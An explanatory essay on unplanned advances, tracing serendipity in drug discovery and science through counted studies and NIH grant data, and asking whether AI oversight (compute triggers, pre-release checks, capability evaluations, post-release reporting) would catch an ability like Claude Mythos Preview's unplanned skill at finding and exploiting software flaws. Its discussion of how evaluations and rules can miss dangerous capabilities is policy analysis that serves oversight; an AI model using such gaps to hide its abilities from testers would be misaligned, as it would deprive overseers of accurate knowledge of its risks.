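# Unplanned advances in AI capability and whether oversight can catch them

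## What counts as an unplanned advance

An unplanned advance is a new ability or finding that the people who produced it were not aiming for. Chemists and physicians have reported many, and AI developers now describe some of their models' abilities in the same way. Such advances complicate oversight because regulators, funders and review boards often decide what to examine based on the purpose researchers state in advance.

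The drug sildenafil, which Pfizer launched as Viagra, is a standard medical example of an unplanned advance. *Sildenafil* (Ghofrani, Osterloh and Grimminger, 2006) traces its history. In 1986 Pfizer formed a team in Britain to find a compound that blocks PDE5, an enzyme in the muscle of blood vessels. Blocking it relaxes the vessels, and the team hoped to treat angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood flow to the heart. Human trials began in 1991. The following year, some healthy volunteers who took the drug three times a day for ten days reported erections, along with headaches and indigestion. The researchers thought the erections were a minor effect and kept working on heart disease. By mid-1993 the angina project was in trouble because the drug wore off within hours and interacted with nitrates, which many angina patients already took. Pfizer ran its first trial in men with erectile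 dysfunction late that year, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for that use in March 1998.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that exploited them. An earlier Anthropic model had almost always failed to write such attacks unaided. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A commentator in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suspected that the gains instead came from explicit and serious reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and is trained on their scores.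 Only Anthropic's training records could show which account is right.

How often are advances in AI unplanned, and would existing government and company rules catch one that nobody had announced?

### Serendipity

An older word, serendipity, covers part of what "unplanned advance" means. Horace Walpole coined it in 1754 from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, who discovered, "by accidents and sagacity", things they were not looking for (quoted in Copeland 2019, *On serendipity in science*). Walpole meant the word to require both an accident and the wit to see its value.

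In 1948, Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who brought the word "serendipity" into social science, defined it as the observation of an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that leads someone to develop a new theory or extend an old one. He found Walpole's definition too restrictive for science because it excluded every discovery that the researcher had wanted to make. Merton's definition includes a chemist who gets the intended result through an accidental spill.

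On this point the idea of an unplanned advance follows Walpole, because it depends on what people were aiming for. Both writers treat serendipity as always welcome, but an unplanned advance, such as an ability to break into computers, may not be.

Ohid Yaqub, a researcher at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 examples that somebody had called serendipitous. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) sorts them into four types, each named after a person, based on whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and what the discovery solved.

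In Walpolian serendipity a targeted search solves a different problem. Yaqub puts sildenafil here.

In the Mertonian type, researchers solve the problem they set out to solve, but by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had spent ten years looking for a way to make rubber withstand heat when he discovered vulcanisation by accidentally letting a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

In Bushian serendipity, an untargeted search solves an existing problem. The term comes from Vannevar Bush, who wrote the plan for American science policy after the Second World War. In 1879, Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which led him to saccharin.

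The Stephanian type, named after Paula Stephan, is an untargeted search whose result solves a problem that comes up later. In 1903, Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that the fragments held together, because a dried film of cellulose nitrate coated the inside. When he later learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents, he used what he had seen to develop safety glass.

Goodyear made his discovery by accident, but it was not an unplanned advance, because he found what he was looking for. Historians can honestly reach quite different totals for the same set of discoveries, depending on whether they count accidents or results the discoverer wasn't seeking.

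Yaqub also identified four mechanisms behind these episodes. A discovery is theory-led when an existing expectation makes an odd result stand out. The experimenters who found uranium fission had asked whether irradiating uranium produces radium, a question specific enough that a strange answer was hard to miss. Observer-led discoveries depend on who is looking. By Yaqub's account, some 500 people attended a 1912 lecture at which William Ramsay ran an electric charge through his newly discovered gases, and only Georges Claude saw that the glow could be used for a commercial lamp. Error-borne discoveries start with a mistake, as when mercury fumes from a spilled jar brought out the image on a photographic plate that Louis Daguerre had put away as a failure. Network-emergent discoveries need several people. Peter Agre kept finding an unwanted protein while trying to isolate a blood-group antigen.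 His haematology professor suggested that it was a channel in the cell membrane, and Agre went on to prove it.

Yaqub thinks that each mechanism is necessary to some degree and that none is likely to be enough alone. The history of sildenafil supports this. The volunteers' reports changed nothing at first. According to Ghofrani and colleagues, the decision to run a trial also drew on new research by Louis Ignarro and others, who had shown that the nerves of the penis release nitric oxide during arousal. Nitric oxide starts the chain of signals that a PDE5 blocker prolongs, which explained the side effect and made it look like a treatment.

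These examples show how discoveries can happen, but not how often they happen that way. Yaqub required only that a story be plausible. Merton had filled his margins with reminders to check whether the anecdotes were true, but he never managed to resolve most of them.

### Whose aim, and when

Real cases are hard to sort. Yaqub points out that Goodyear seems to have been searching for nothing in particular if one looks only at the moment by the stove, but he had spent the previous ten years on a single problem. Fahlberg's broad remit looks narrower given that a sugar import company had set up his research programme. Timing also affects the classification. The surprises with sildenafil and minoxidil look much alike, but Yaqub classes sildenafil as Walpolian because Pfizer changed course before the drug reached the market. Minoxidil is classed as Bushian because it was already in use against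 high blood pressure when people noticed that it regrew hair.

Anthropic's statement about Mythos is imprecise in a similar way. The company was trying to build a model that was better at coding, and Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that help it patch flaws also help it exploit them. Whether its hacking ability was unplanned therefore depends on how broadly the company's aim is described. Anyone counting unplanned advances has to decide beforehand whose aim matters, how specifically to describe it, and as of what date.

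Copeland makes the stronger claim that people can call a discovery serendipitous only in retrospect, because they must first establish that it was valuable. John Cade noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, but this became the start of a discovery in psychiatry only once he had shown that lithium treats mania. If Copeland is right, regulators cannot identify serendipitous projects when they begin. "Unplanned" is a little easier to apply than "serendipitous", since a laboratory can write down its aims and compare them with a result as soon as someone notices it.

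### How developers build and test a model

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs the program on an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety document for one of its 2026 models, lists publicly available internet material among the sources of its training data. No one specifies during pretraining which skills the program should acquire.

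Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The developer sets tasks, such as programming problems that a computer can mark, lets the model attempt them many times, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The dispute over Mythos centres on this stage because the developer chooses targets here, through the tasks and scores. Developers call all the training and refinement after pretraining "post-training". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers' claims that they were not aiming for an advance may therefore be harder to believe for recent models than for older ones, though training on one set of tasks can still improve a model at others.

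A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager use the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. General-purpose models now have a wide range of uses, including protein design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented laboratory evidence that proteins designed with GPT-6 models bind to their targets.

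A capability is a kind of task that a model can do under some set of instructions and tools. The instructions and tools matter because a model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it has time to reason or can run code. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out what a model can do. OpenAI shows GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, and its *GPT-5.6 August update* says the company measures capabilities at maximum effort to get an upper bound. That bound applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers tried.

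An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are designed around a danger someone has already identified. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, testers looked for abilities relevant to biological misuse, with OpenAI's content filters switched off so they could probe further. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. It began with questions in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text, and now simulates multi-step attacks.

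### Three different surprises

People who call an AI ability unexpected can mean that nobody was aiming for it, that it came early, or that it had been in the model for some time before anyone found it. Anderljung and colleagues group all three under the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They write that abilities appear or improve suddenly, and that researchers keep finding others through prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Grouping them does little harm to their argument for intensive testing before and after release. It is a bigger problem for estimating how much progress was unplanned, and it obscures that oversight misses each kind in a different way.

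Suppose a company trains a model on mathematics, and the model reaches a standard three years before forecasters expected. This is an unforecast advance, meaning that it comes sooner or is larger than expected, whether or not anyone was aiming for it. The company had the timing wrong, but it knew what to measure and had a mathematics test ready. If nobody was aiming for an ability, there may be no test for it. Testers can also miss an ability that was in the model all along. Even if they test carefully before release and report their results honestly, a user may later find a better way of asking that reveals the ability.

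One ability can surprise people in more than one of these ways, and it can surprise some people but not others. Anthropic says it did not aim for Mythos's hacking skill, but AISI had been measuring that kind of skill for years, and called Mythos a step up in a field where performance was already improving quickly. So outsiders may already be testing for an ability that its makers did not plan. That is the best case for oversight, which is harder when nobody is testing for the ability.

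The term "emergent ability" also causes confusion. Researchers use it for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that the smaller models' scores did not predict. A company may still have aimed for such an ability and spent heavily to get it. But when Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos's abilities "emerged", they mean that the abilities were a by-product.

### The working parts of oversight

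Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers assess a model's risks, have outside experts examine it, base release decisions on the results, and keep monitoring the model once people are using it. Bengio and colleagues recommend layering several practices. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* lists threat modelling (working out in advance where the vulnerabilities lie), capability evaluations and incident reporting among these practices. Schemes of this kind have four parts, and an unplanned advance can get past any of them.

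The trigger is the fact that brings a piece of work under a rule. It may be a stated aim, an item on a list, a result, or an amount of computing. A trigger based on the amount of computing is a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A rule that depends on stated aims will miss an ability that nobody stated as an aim. A compute threshold applies whatever the developer intended, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

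The check before release is whatever a developer must do or show before the public gets the model. Its strictest form is licensing, which forbids release, or even development, until an authority approves. Developers also use models internally that they have not released and may never release, and a check that applies only at release does not cover this use.

The test is the evaluation itself, and its results depend on what the testers thought to try and how hard they tried.

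Reporting during use covers what users, developers and outside researchers report once a model is in use. This kind of reporting worked for sildenafil, though slowly. Volunteers told the researchers about an effect unrelated to angina, and Pfizer acted on it the following year. The company then had to justify the drug again for the new use, and by 1997 it had 21 trials showing that the drug worked. By contrast, someone who finds a new ability in a released AI model can usually use it the same day.

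## How often drugs and major discoveries were unintended

Estimates of how often scientists discover things by chance range from about 1.5% to 50%. The highest figure has the weakest support, since Times Higher Education attributes it only to "some observers". Researchers who counted by a stated method got lower figures, and much of the variation comes from what they counted. Most of them included lucky routes to a result scientists were already seeking, as Merton's definition does, so their figures overstate how often advances were unplanned. The figures are probably too low in other ways.

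### Drugs on the market

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, tried to count every marketed drug whose discovery involved chance. From three books on the history of drugs and one review paper, they collected every story in which someone recognized the value of a chance event. They then used DrugBank, a public database, to narrow the list to approved small-molecule drugs still in clinical use. This left 84 drugs, or 5.8% of the 1,437 approved small-molecule drugs that DrugBank listed.

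Thirty-one of the 84 began with a laboratory incident, as the cancer drug cisplatin did. The other 53 came from the clinic. Dimenhydrinate, for example, was intended as an antihistamine, but someone in a clinical trial noticed that it helped with travel sickness.

The clinical group, 3.7% of the market, is the closer match to an unplanned advance, because Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues describe it as drugs that turned out to help conditions other than the ones their makers had in mind. Dimenhydrinate's makers, for example, were not looking for a travel-sickness pill. Confusingly, they also call all 53 drugs in this group "pseudoserendipitous", a word for reaching a sought goal by accident, which is nearly the opposite. Some of the 31 laboratory drugs were presumably unplanned too, but the paper does not separate them from those that reached an intended result by luck.

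The paper's tables show that 36 of the 84 drugs are supported by only one of its four sources. Requiring two sources would leave 48 drugs, or 3.3%. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues point out that the true share could instead be larger, because four sources cannot contain every accident and researchers may leave accidents out of their accounts. Both objections are fair, and nobody has measured which matters more. The denominator is also uncertain, since an earlier survey cited in the paper found only 1,204 small-molecule drugs in clinical use, which would raise the share from 5.8% to 7.0%.

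### Why derivatives multiply the figure by four

Chemists often make new drugs by slightly altering the molecule of one that works. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues searched DrugBank for drugs that resembled one of the 84 in structure and treated the same condition. They found 263 of these derivatives. Adding them to the original 84 gives 347 drugs, which is 24.1% of the market and 4.1 times the original number.

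The 84 accidental drugs have 263 derivatives, an average of about three each, but these are spread very unevenly. Twenty-six of the drugs have none. Penicillin has 21, while chlordiazepoxide (an early tranquilliser in the same family as Valium) and the antihistamine promethazine have 20 each. Eight drugs account for 116 of the 263 derivatives.

So a few judgements determine much of the total. Excluding griseofulvin, an antifungal with no derivatives, would lower the 24.1% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while excluding penicillin would remove 22 drugs and lower it by a point and a half. People disagree about penicillin. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, treats Alexander Fleming's discovery as true serendipity because he had not been seeking it. According to Foster and Ellis (2014), in *Serendipity and its study*, Pek van Andel, who studied more than a thousand examples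 of serendipity, classed it as a result that was sought but arrived in a surprising way.

The promethazine family is doubtful for another reason. The paper lists promethazine as an antihistamine, but more than half of the family's 20 members, including chlorpromazine, are antipsychotics. A strict reading of the same-condition rule would exclude those. The paper also counts dicoumarol twice, once as an accidental discovery and again, under a variant spelling, as a derivative of warfarin. The duplicate barely changes the total, but the promethazine family accounts for nearly one and a half percentage points of it.

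A count of unplanned advances should leave out most of the derivatives, because somebody who modifies penicillin knows what the product is for. The 24.1% is better read as a measure of dependence, the share of today's drugs that were either discovered by accident or derived from one that was. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues go further and suggest that the world might never have had these drugs without the curiosity and sagacity of their discoverers. Tracing drugs back to an accidental discovery cannot establish that, because another laboratory might have found the same parent drug a few years later.

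The 5.8% figure understates how often a new *family* of drugs began by accident, because it excludes derivatives from the numerator but not from the denominator. Many of the other 1,090 drugs must be variations on planned drugs, so they would need to be sorted into families too. If each of them started its own family, accidents began 84 of 1,174 families, or 7.2%. If their families are the same average size as the accidental ones, there are about 264 of them, and the share is again 24%. It would be higher still if planned drugs attract more imitators than accidental ones. The published data are not enough to determine the actual share.

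Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues conclude that chance was behind 31 of 88 anticancer drugs, or 35.2%, but only 13 of the 31 (14.8% of the 88) were themselves discovered by accident. One is mechlorethamine, which goes back to a wartime observation by an army doctor, Stewart Alexander, that nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon, depleted white blood cells. The other 18 are derivatives. For all drugs, the corresponding shares are 24.1% with derivatives and 5.8% without. Accidents seem to have mattered more for cancer drugs on either measure, though with only 13 direct cases, reclassifying one doubtful case would change the direct share by more than a percentage point.

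### Antidepressants after the 1950s

Of the 53 drugs from the clinic, 17 act on the brain and nerves, the largest group. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues say this is because it is hard to design a molecule that can pass from the blood into the brain, and because there are few laboratory models of mental illness. Without such models, much depends on what doctors happen to see in patients.

A newer study of one group of these drugs reached a very different result. In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025) examined 20 antidepressants, from Prozac's generation to the present, using the original papers, company documents and interviews with the people involved. For each drug, they asked whether chance played a part in the initial finding and in a later one, which gives four possible patterns: chance at both stages, chance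 first and planning afterwards, planning first and chance afterwards, or no chance at all.

Eighteen of the 20 drugs followed the last pattern and none followed the first. The two mixed cases were moclobemide and esketamine. Moclobemide came out of a Swiss programme to find drugs that lower blood fats. It didn't lower them, but in rats it blocked monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that older antidepressants also block, so its developers pursued it as an antidepressant instead. Esketamine is a form of ketamine, an anaesthetic whose effect on depression was discovered in people taking it illicitly.

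Two of the 20 drugs in this sample (10%), moclobemide and esketamine, were unplanned advances, although none of the 20 counts as purely serendipitous. In each case, the chemists were looking for something else. The two drugs count as mixed only because planned work came before or after the surprise, and sildenafil would be mixed on the same criteria.

The choice of sample affects that figure in several small ways. Escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image forms that make up citalopram, and levomilnacipran is related to milnacipran in the same way. Desvenlafaxine is what the body turns venlafaxine into. López-Muñoz and colleagues count all six drugs separately, which adds three to the number of planned discoveries. Atomoxetine began as an antidepressant but unexpectedly proved more useful for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. It is not among the 20 because a sample of antidepressants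 leaves out drugs that ended up with another use.

Whether fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, counts as an accidental discovery depends on how far back one looks. Its developers wanted a drug that would act on serotonin alone and spare patients the heart problems that older antidepressants could cause. They made 55 related compounds and picked the most potent and selective. López-Muñoz and colleagues class this as planned work. Yet the team was building on what others had learned from imipramine, and it took a chemical lead from antihistamines such as diphenhydramine. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues list both imipramine and diphenhydramine as accidental discoveries, but they do not list fluoxetine as a derivative of either. Neither study therefore counts fluoxetine as accidental, even though it owes a good deal to two accidental discoveries.

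Earlier work by López-Muñoz's group had found that chance played a part in the discovery of most psychiatric drugs of the 1950s. Together, the earlier and later results suggest that unplanned discovery became less common in the field as chemists learned which brain chemicals to target. If so, figures for all marketed drugs, which mix several decades, may overstate the rate for drugs now in development. But doctors have also had less time to find unexpected effects of recent drugs. By López-Muñoz and colleagues' dating, esketamine reached psychiatry 57 years after its discovery in 1962. Vilazodone and vortioxetine reached the clinic only in 2011 and 2013, and doctors may yet find that they have other effects.

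### Nobel prizes and other breakthroughs

Alexander Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) has the broadest sample of breakthroughs across science, with more than 750 major discoveries. According to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post about the paper, these include all 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2022. Krauss took the rest from leading textbooks, including lists of the hundred greatest scientists. About one in six of the discoveries, or roughly 125, involved a reported serendipitous moment.

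That figure combines all fields, and chemistry and medicine both contribute to it. *From America to Viagra* (2016) names two Nobel Prizes in Chemistry for chance discoveries: the 1996 prize for fullerenes, which are carbon molecules, and the 2000 prize for plastics that conduct electricity. In medicine, it names penicillin and the bacteria that cause ulcers. These examples don't show how often discoveries in either field were unintended.

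The one-in-six figure is based on what people reported, and one can accept it without accepting Krauss's explanation. He argues that the discoveries people call serendipitous tend to follow soon after somebody builds a powerful new tool, which lets researchers see things they were not looking for. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube revealed X-rays, and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discovery. He therefore thinks science can deliberately speed up discovery by building better tools. *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (Krauss, 2026) makes the case for tools at book length.

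The argument works well against the idea that breakthroughs happen at random, and it weakens the suggestion that the world would have gone without penicillin if Fleming had tidied up sooner. It is much weaker evidence that the discoveries were intended. According to Krauss, new methods help to predict breakthroughs whether or not anyone calls those breakthroughs serendipitous, so the presence of a new tool doesn't distinguish planned discoveries from unplanned ones. Even if ten laboratories could have found X-rays with a discharge tube, all ten might have been using the tube for something else.

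*The Nobel Prizes for Serendipity*, an article from the American science-education group NCSE, describes an unintended discovery in Japan. Physicists built the Kamioka Observatory to look for the decay of protons, and they had to filter out neutrinos, which are very light particles, as noise. In time they discovered from this noise that neutrinos change from one type to another, which proves that they have mass. Takaaki Kajita shared the 2015 Nobel Prize in Physics for the finding.

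There is also a selection problem, because starting from breakthroughs and looking back for new tools favors tools that succeeded. Measuring how well new tools predict surprises would also require counting the tools that led to little. Still, if Krauss is even partly right, anyone who wants early warning of unplanned discoveries would do well to watch new instruments and methods as well as researchers' stated purposes.

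The share was higher in a smaller sample. Simonton reports that about 25% of the 100 scientific discoveries in an analysis by the philosopher Paul Thagard, published in 2012, relied on chance "in some significant way". The phrase is loose, and Simonton's own theory of creativity helps show what it can include.

Simonton gives an idea three scores between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is how likely the scientist was to come up with the idea at the outset. The second, *u*, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, *v*, is how much the scientist knew about its usefulness beforehand. Creativity is then

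*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

An educated hunch with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. A major chance discovery scores close to 1, because *p* and *v* are both zero. Fleming would never have thought of contaminating a dish of bacteria with mould on purpose, and he had no reason to expect anything good from it. Both values are also zero for Archimedes' solution to the gold crown problem, although he had been looking for it. In Simonton's view, the only difference is that Archimedes knew in advance what a useful answer would look like. Simonton therefore thinks the distinction between sought and unsought discoveries matters little to his analysis.

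That may be fine for a theory of creativity, but the formula has no term for what the scientist was looking for, so a share of discoveries based on "chance" in this sense counts Archimedes and Fleming in the same category.

### What authors said about their most-cited papers

*Using Citation-Classics to Study the Incidence of Serendipity in Scientific Discovery* (Campanario, 1996) draws on 205 commentaries from "Citation Classics", a feature in the periodical *Current Contents* in which scientists looked back on their heavily cited papers. All 205 commentaries were on papers among the 400 most cited. In 17 of them (8.3%), the scientist mentioned some kind of serendipity.

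He separated the cases in which a project reached its goal by accident from those in which researchers found something unrelated to the original project. Only the second kind is an unplanned advance, so cases of the first kind should be subtracted from the 8.3%.

Campanario then went back to the original papers behind the 17 commentaries and found the accident explained or sufficiently hinted at in only five. A reader relying on the scientific papers alone would have found serendipity in 5 of 205, or 2.4%. In this small sample, about 70% of the accidents that scientists later acknowledged could not be identified from the original papers.

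Scientists have reasons to leave chance out of their accounts. According to Foster and Ellis, Campanario thought that admitting to chance casts doubt on the value of academic training and conflicts with the picture of science as fully under control. Some scientists may also be reluctant to admit that the work they are honoured for was an accident. Michael Faraday acknowledged that he had described the results of his electrical experiments "not as they were obtained" but in the way that gave the most concise view of the whole.

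A stricter search gives a much smaller number. Foster and Ellis also describe a 2012 study by Abigail McBirnie, who searched Citation Classics for the word "serendipity" and its close relatives. She kept only accounts of the author's own experience and found 76, about 1.5% of the commentaries she analysed. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) likewise put use of the word at 1% to 2%. The samples differ, since Campanario read only commentaries on the very most-cited papers, but much of the gap must come from the search method, because scientists can describe a lucky accident without using the word.

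McBirnie concluded that discovery without serendipity is far more common than discovery with it. That seems right even if her figure for serendipity is several times too low. Accidents look common because there are so many anecdotes about them, while people rarely tell stories about experiments that went as expected.

### Stories, failures and the unit of counting

All of these counts depend on how people described the discoveries, and those descriptions can overstate or understate the role of chance. Van Andel's classification includes exaggerated serendipity, such as Newton's apple, and hidden or denied serendipity, such as the discovery that heparin prevents blood clots. Popular histories of medicine probably tend to overstate chance, and scientific papers to understate it. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues relied mostly on books, including one called *Happy Accidents*, while López-Muñoz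 and colleagues relied heavily on original papers and company documents, which may partly explain why they found so little chance.

The counts also leave out failures. About nine in ten drug candidates fail in clinical trials or at registration, according to *Historical Perspective and Current Trends in Anticancer Drug Development*, so the accidental share of marketed drugs may differ from the accidental share of candidates. Suppose 940 planned candidates and 60 accidental ones enter trials, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. Six of the 100 resulting drugs are accidental, the same 6% share as among candidates. If accidental candidates succeeded twice as often, 30 of them would produce the same six drugs, but they would make up only about 3% of candidates.

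Counts of successful discoveries must understate how often research produces something unplanned, because they miss the surprises that nobody followed up. Simonton remarks that most bacteriologists of Fleming's day would have sterilised the spoiled dish and started again. While working on a radio antenna for Bell Telephone Laboratories, Karl Jansky found that some radio waves came from the centre of the Milky Way. He wanted to pursue this, but his superiors thought it a distraction from transatlantic telephone calls. His finding survived because other people took it up.

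Counts of serendipity leave out unwelcome surprises. Zimelidine, the first drug of Prozac's type to reach the market, went on sale in 1982 and was later withdrawn after some patients developed serious neurological complications. Those complications were as unplanned as anything in the history of sildenafil, but a count of serendipity would not include them. This is a large gap for anyone interested in oversight, because harmful surprises are the most important to catch.

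Finally, the results depend on what counts as one discovery. Penicillin counts as one Nobel prize in Krauss's sample and as 22 marketed drugs in Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues' larger total. Neither choice is wrong, but the results can't sensibly be averaged. A count that starts from successes also can't give the odds that a given project will lead to a result its planners did not intend. Estimating those odds requires records made before the outcome was known, such as grant applications.

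The most relevant figures for unintended results are the 3.7% of marketed drugs that came from the clinic and the 10% of newer antidepressants. The higher figures for major discoveries include an unknown number of cases in which luck helped people reach a goal they already had.

| Study | Unit counted | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | Marketed small-molecule drugs | A chance event, in the laboratory or the clinic, that somebody recognised and used | 84 of 1,437 (5.8%) |
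| The same, clinical cases only | Marketed small-molecule drugs | Drug helped a condition other than the one its makers had in mind | 53 of 1,437 (3.7%) |
| The same, with derivatives | Marketed small-molecule drugs | As in the first row, plus drugs of similar structure and use | 347 of 1,437 (24.1%) |
| The same, cancer only, with derivatives | Anticancer drugs | As in the row above | 31 of 88 (35.2%); 13 of 88 (14.8%) without derivatives |
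| López-Muñoz and colleagues | Newer antidepressants | Chance in the initial finding, a later one, or both | 2 of 20 (10%), both mixed cases |
| *Predictable serendipity* | Nobel-winning and other major discoveries | Somebody reported a serendipitous moment | About 1 in 6 of more than 750 |
| Thagard, as reported by Simonton | Breakthrough discoveries | Relied on chance in some significant way | About 25% of 100 |
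| Campanario | Authors' commentaries on highly cited papers | Author mentions some kind of serendipity | 17 of 205 (8.3%) |
| McBirnie, as reported by Foster and Ellis | Authors' commentaries on highly cited papers | First-person account that uses the word "serendipity" or a close relative | 76 commentaries (about 1.5%) |

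## How often funded research departs from its stated aim

The best evidence on how well a grant's stated aim predicts its results comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) compared NIH grants with the papers that followed and found that 70% of the papers fell into at least one subject category that NIH had not assigned to the grant. Only 13% shared no category with their grant.

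### The argument over targeting

Scientists and politicians argued about how closely research should be directed long before anyone had data on how often it departs from its aim. In his 1945 plan for American science, Vannevar Bush wrote that medical discoveries often came "from remote and unexpected sources", and he wanted the government to fund basic research with little political direction. Senator Harley Kilgore instead wanted research aimed at particular social and economic problems. The economist Bhaven Sampat writes in *Taking Stock* that NIH largely followed Bush. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran its first grants programme, told scientists in 1946 that departures from a line of research often led to more important findings than the original line did.

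The argument came back whenever somebody wanted NIH to spend its money differently. During the War on Cancer, campaigners frustrated with the agency's preference for basic science tried to take the National Cancer Institute out of it. In 1997, when critics complained that NIH's spending did not match the burden of disease, its director Harold Varmus replied that "research aimed in one direction frequently provides benefits in an unexpected direction". This reply served NIH's interest in setting its own priorities, but the campaigners had an equally obvious interest in believing that money for a disease produces progress against it. In 2015 Sampat and Yaqub proposed treating serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact", and comparing the aims of grants with their results.

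### How the measure works

Since 2008, NIH has used software to sort its grants into categories such as Atherosclerosis, Genetics and Clinical Research. A grant in Aslan and colleagues' sample has about six categories. NIH does not categorise the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a program to do it, using 90% of the grant abstracts and their NIH categories. They used the other 10% to compare 11 algorithms. The best one gives most weight to words that are frequent in one abstract and rare in the rest. For a typical test abstract, 80% of the categories assigned by either the program or NIH were assigned by both.

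The sample began as 742,339 grant records from 2008 to 2016. Aslan and colleagues removed records without categories or usable abstracts, as well as subprojects and projects that began before 2008, and combined records that belonged to the same project. This left 90,962 grants and 1,251,826 pairs of a grant and one of its papers. For each pair, they checked whether the paper had any categories that the grant lacked, and what share of the paper's categories these made up. They call these categories "unexpected", which means only that the grant lacked them.

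Suppose NIH funds a study of the muscle cells in hardened arteries and assigns it to the research categories Atherosclerosis, Cardiovascular and Genetics. The team publishes four papers.

| Invented paper | Its categories | Share new | Share new after merging similar categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle cells in hardened arteries | Atherosclerosis, Cardiovascular | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| The same cells and blood pressure | Cardiovascular, Hypertension | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
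| A gene active in both arteries and bone | Cardiovascular, Genetics, Osteoporosis | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Bone loss | Osteoporosis | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Three of the four papers count as unexpected. One of them, on blood pressure, is hardly a departure, since anyone who studies arteries might write about hypertension. To deal with such cases, Aslan and colleagues merged the categories into 32 groups, based on how often NIH assigns them to the same grants. Hypertension and Cardiovascular fall into one group, so only two of the four papers still count as unexpected. Only the paper on bone loss is entirely outside the grant's subjects.

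### What they found

Across the real pairs, 70% of papers had at least one new category (58% after merging). On average, 40% of a paper's categories were new (33% after merging), and 13% of papers had no categories in common with their grant (11% after merging).

Some of these departures must be mistakes by the program. To estimate how many, Aslan and colleagues randomly deleted new categories at the program's error rate for each category, and repeated this 100 times. This lowered the 70% to 66% and the 58% to 55%. The correction ignores new categories that the program missed, which could raise both figures. But the error rates come from grant abstracts, the only texts for which NIH's own categories exist, and the program may do worse on papers.

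Two expert reviewers checked the program's results by hand. They read the abstracts of 40 disease-related grants and one paper from each, in scrambled order, and assigned each abstract a code from the International Classification of Diseases. Two pairs dropped out because an abstract fit no code. Using its disease categories, the program had marked 19 of the other 38 pairs as departures, and the reviewers agreed on 18 of them. They also found four departures among the 19 pairs the program had marked as on target. The two methods therefore agreed on 33 of the 38 pairs, and the reviewers found slightly more departures than the program, 22 compared with 19. The check covered only diseases, so it doesn't show how accurate the program is for categories such as Genetics or Clinical Research.

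*Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) looked only at diseases and found a similar result. In most of its 337,573 pairs of grants and papers for four diseases, the grant was for one disease and the paper was about another.

These numbers support both sides of the old argument. Bush and Varmus were right that research often extends into other areas. Kilgore could point out that 87% of papers share at least one category with their grant, so funding for a subject mostly produces work on it.

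### What a new category does not show

The 70% figure doesn't measure how often research produces an unplanned advance. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a category missing from the grant's text may not have surprised the scientists. Grant abstracts are short, and a team studying diabetes may already know that it will also publish on kidney disease. A new category also doesn't make a finding important. Papers in the top 1% by citations had new categories about as often as the rest.

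Joint funding probably inflates the figure too. The 1.25 million pairs involve only 715,961 different papers, so the average paper appears under 1.7 grants. If a heart grant and a cancer grant both fund a study of how a cancer drug affects the heart, each grant lacks a category that the paper has. The paper then counts as unexpected twice, even though the researchers planned exactly that study.

The 70% is also a share of papers, but reviewers approve grants. The average grant in the sample led to about 14 papers, any of which could depart from the grant's stated aim. The share of grants with at least one paper that did so is therefore probably higher than 70%, while the share whose researchers abandoned the subject must be far lower.

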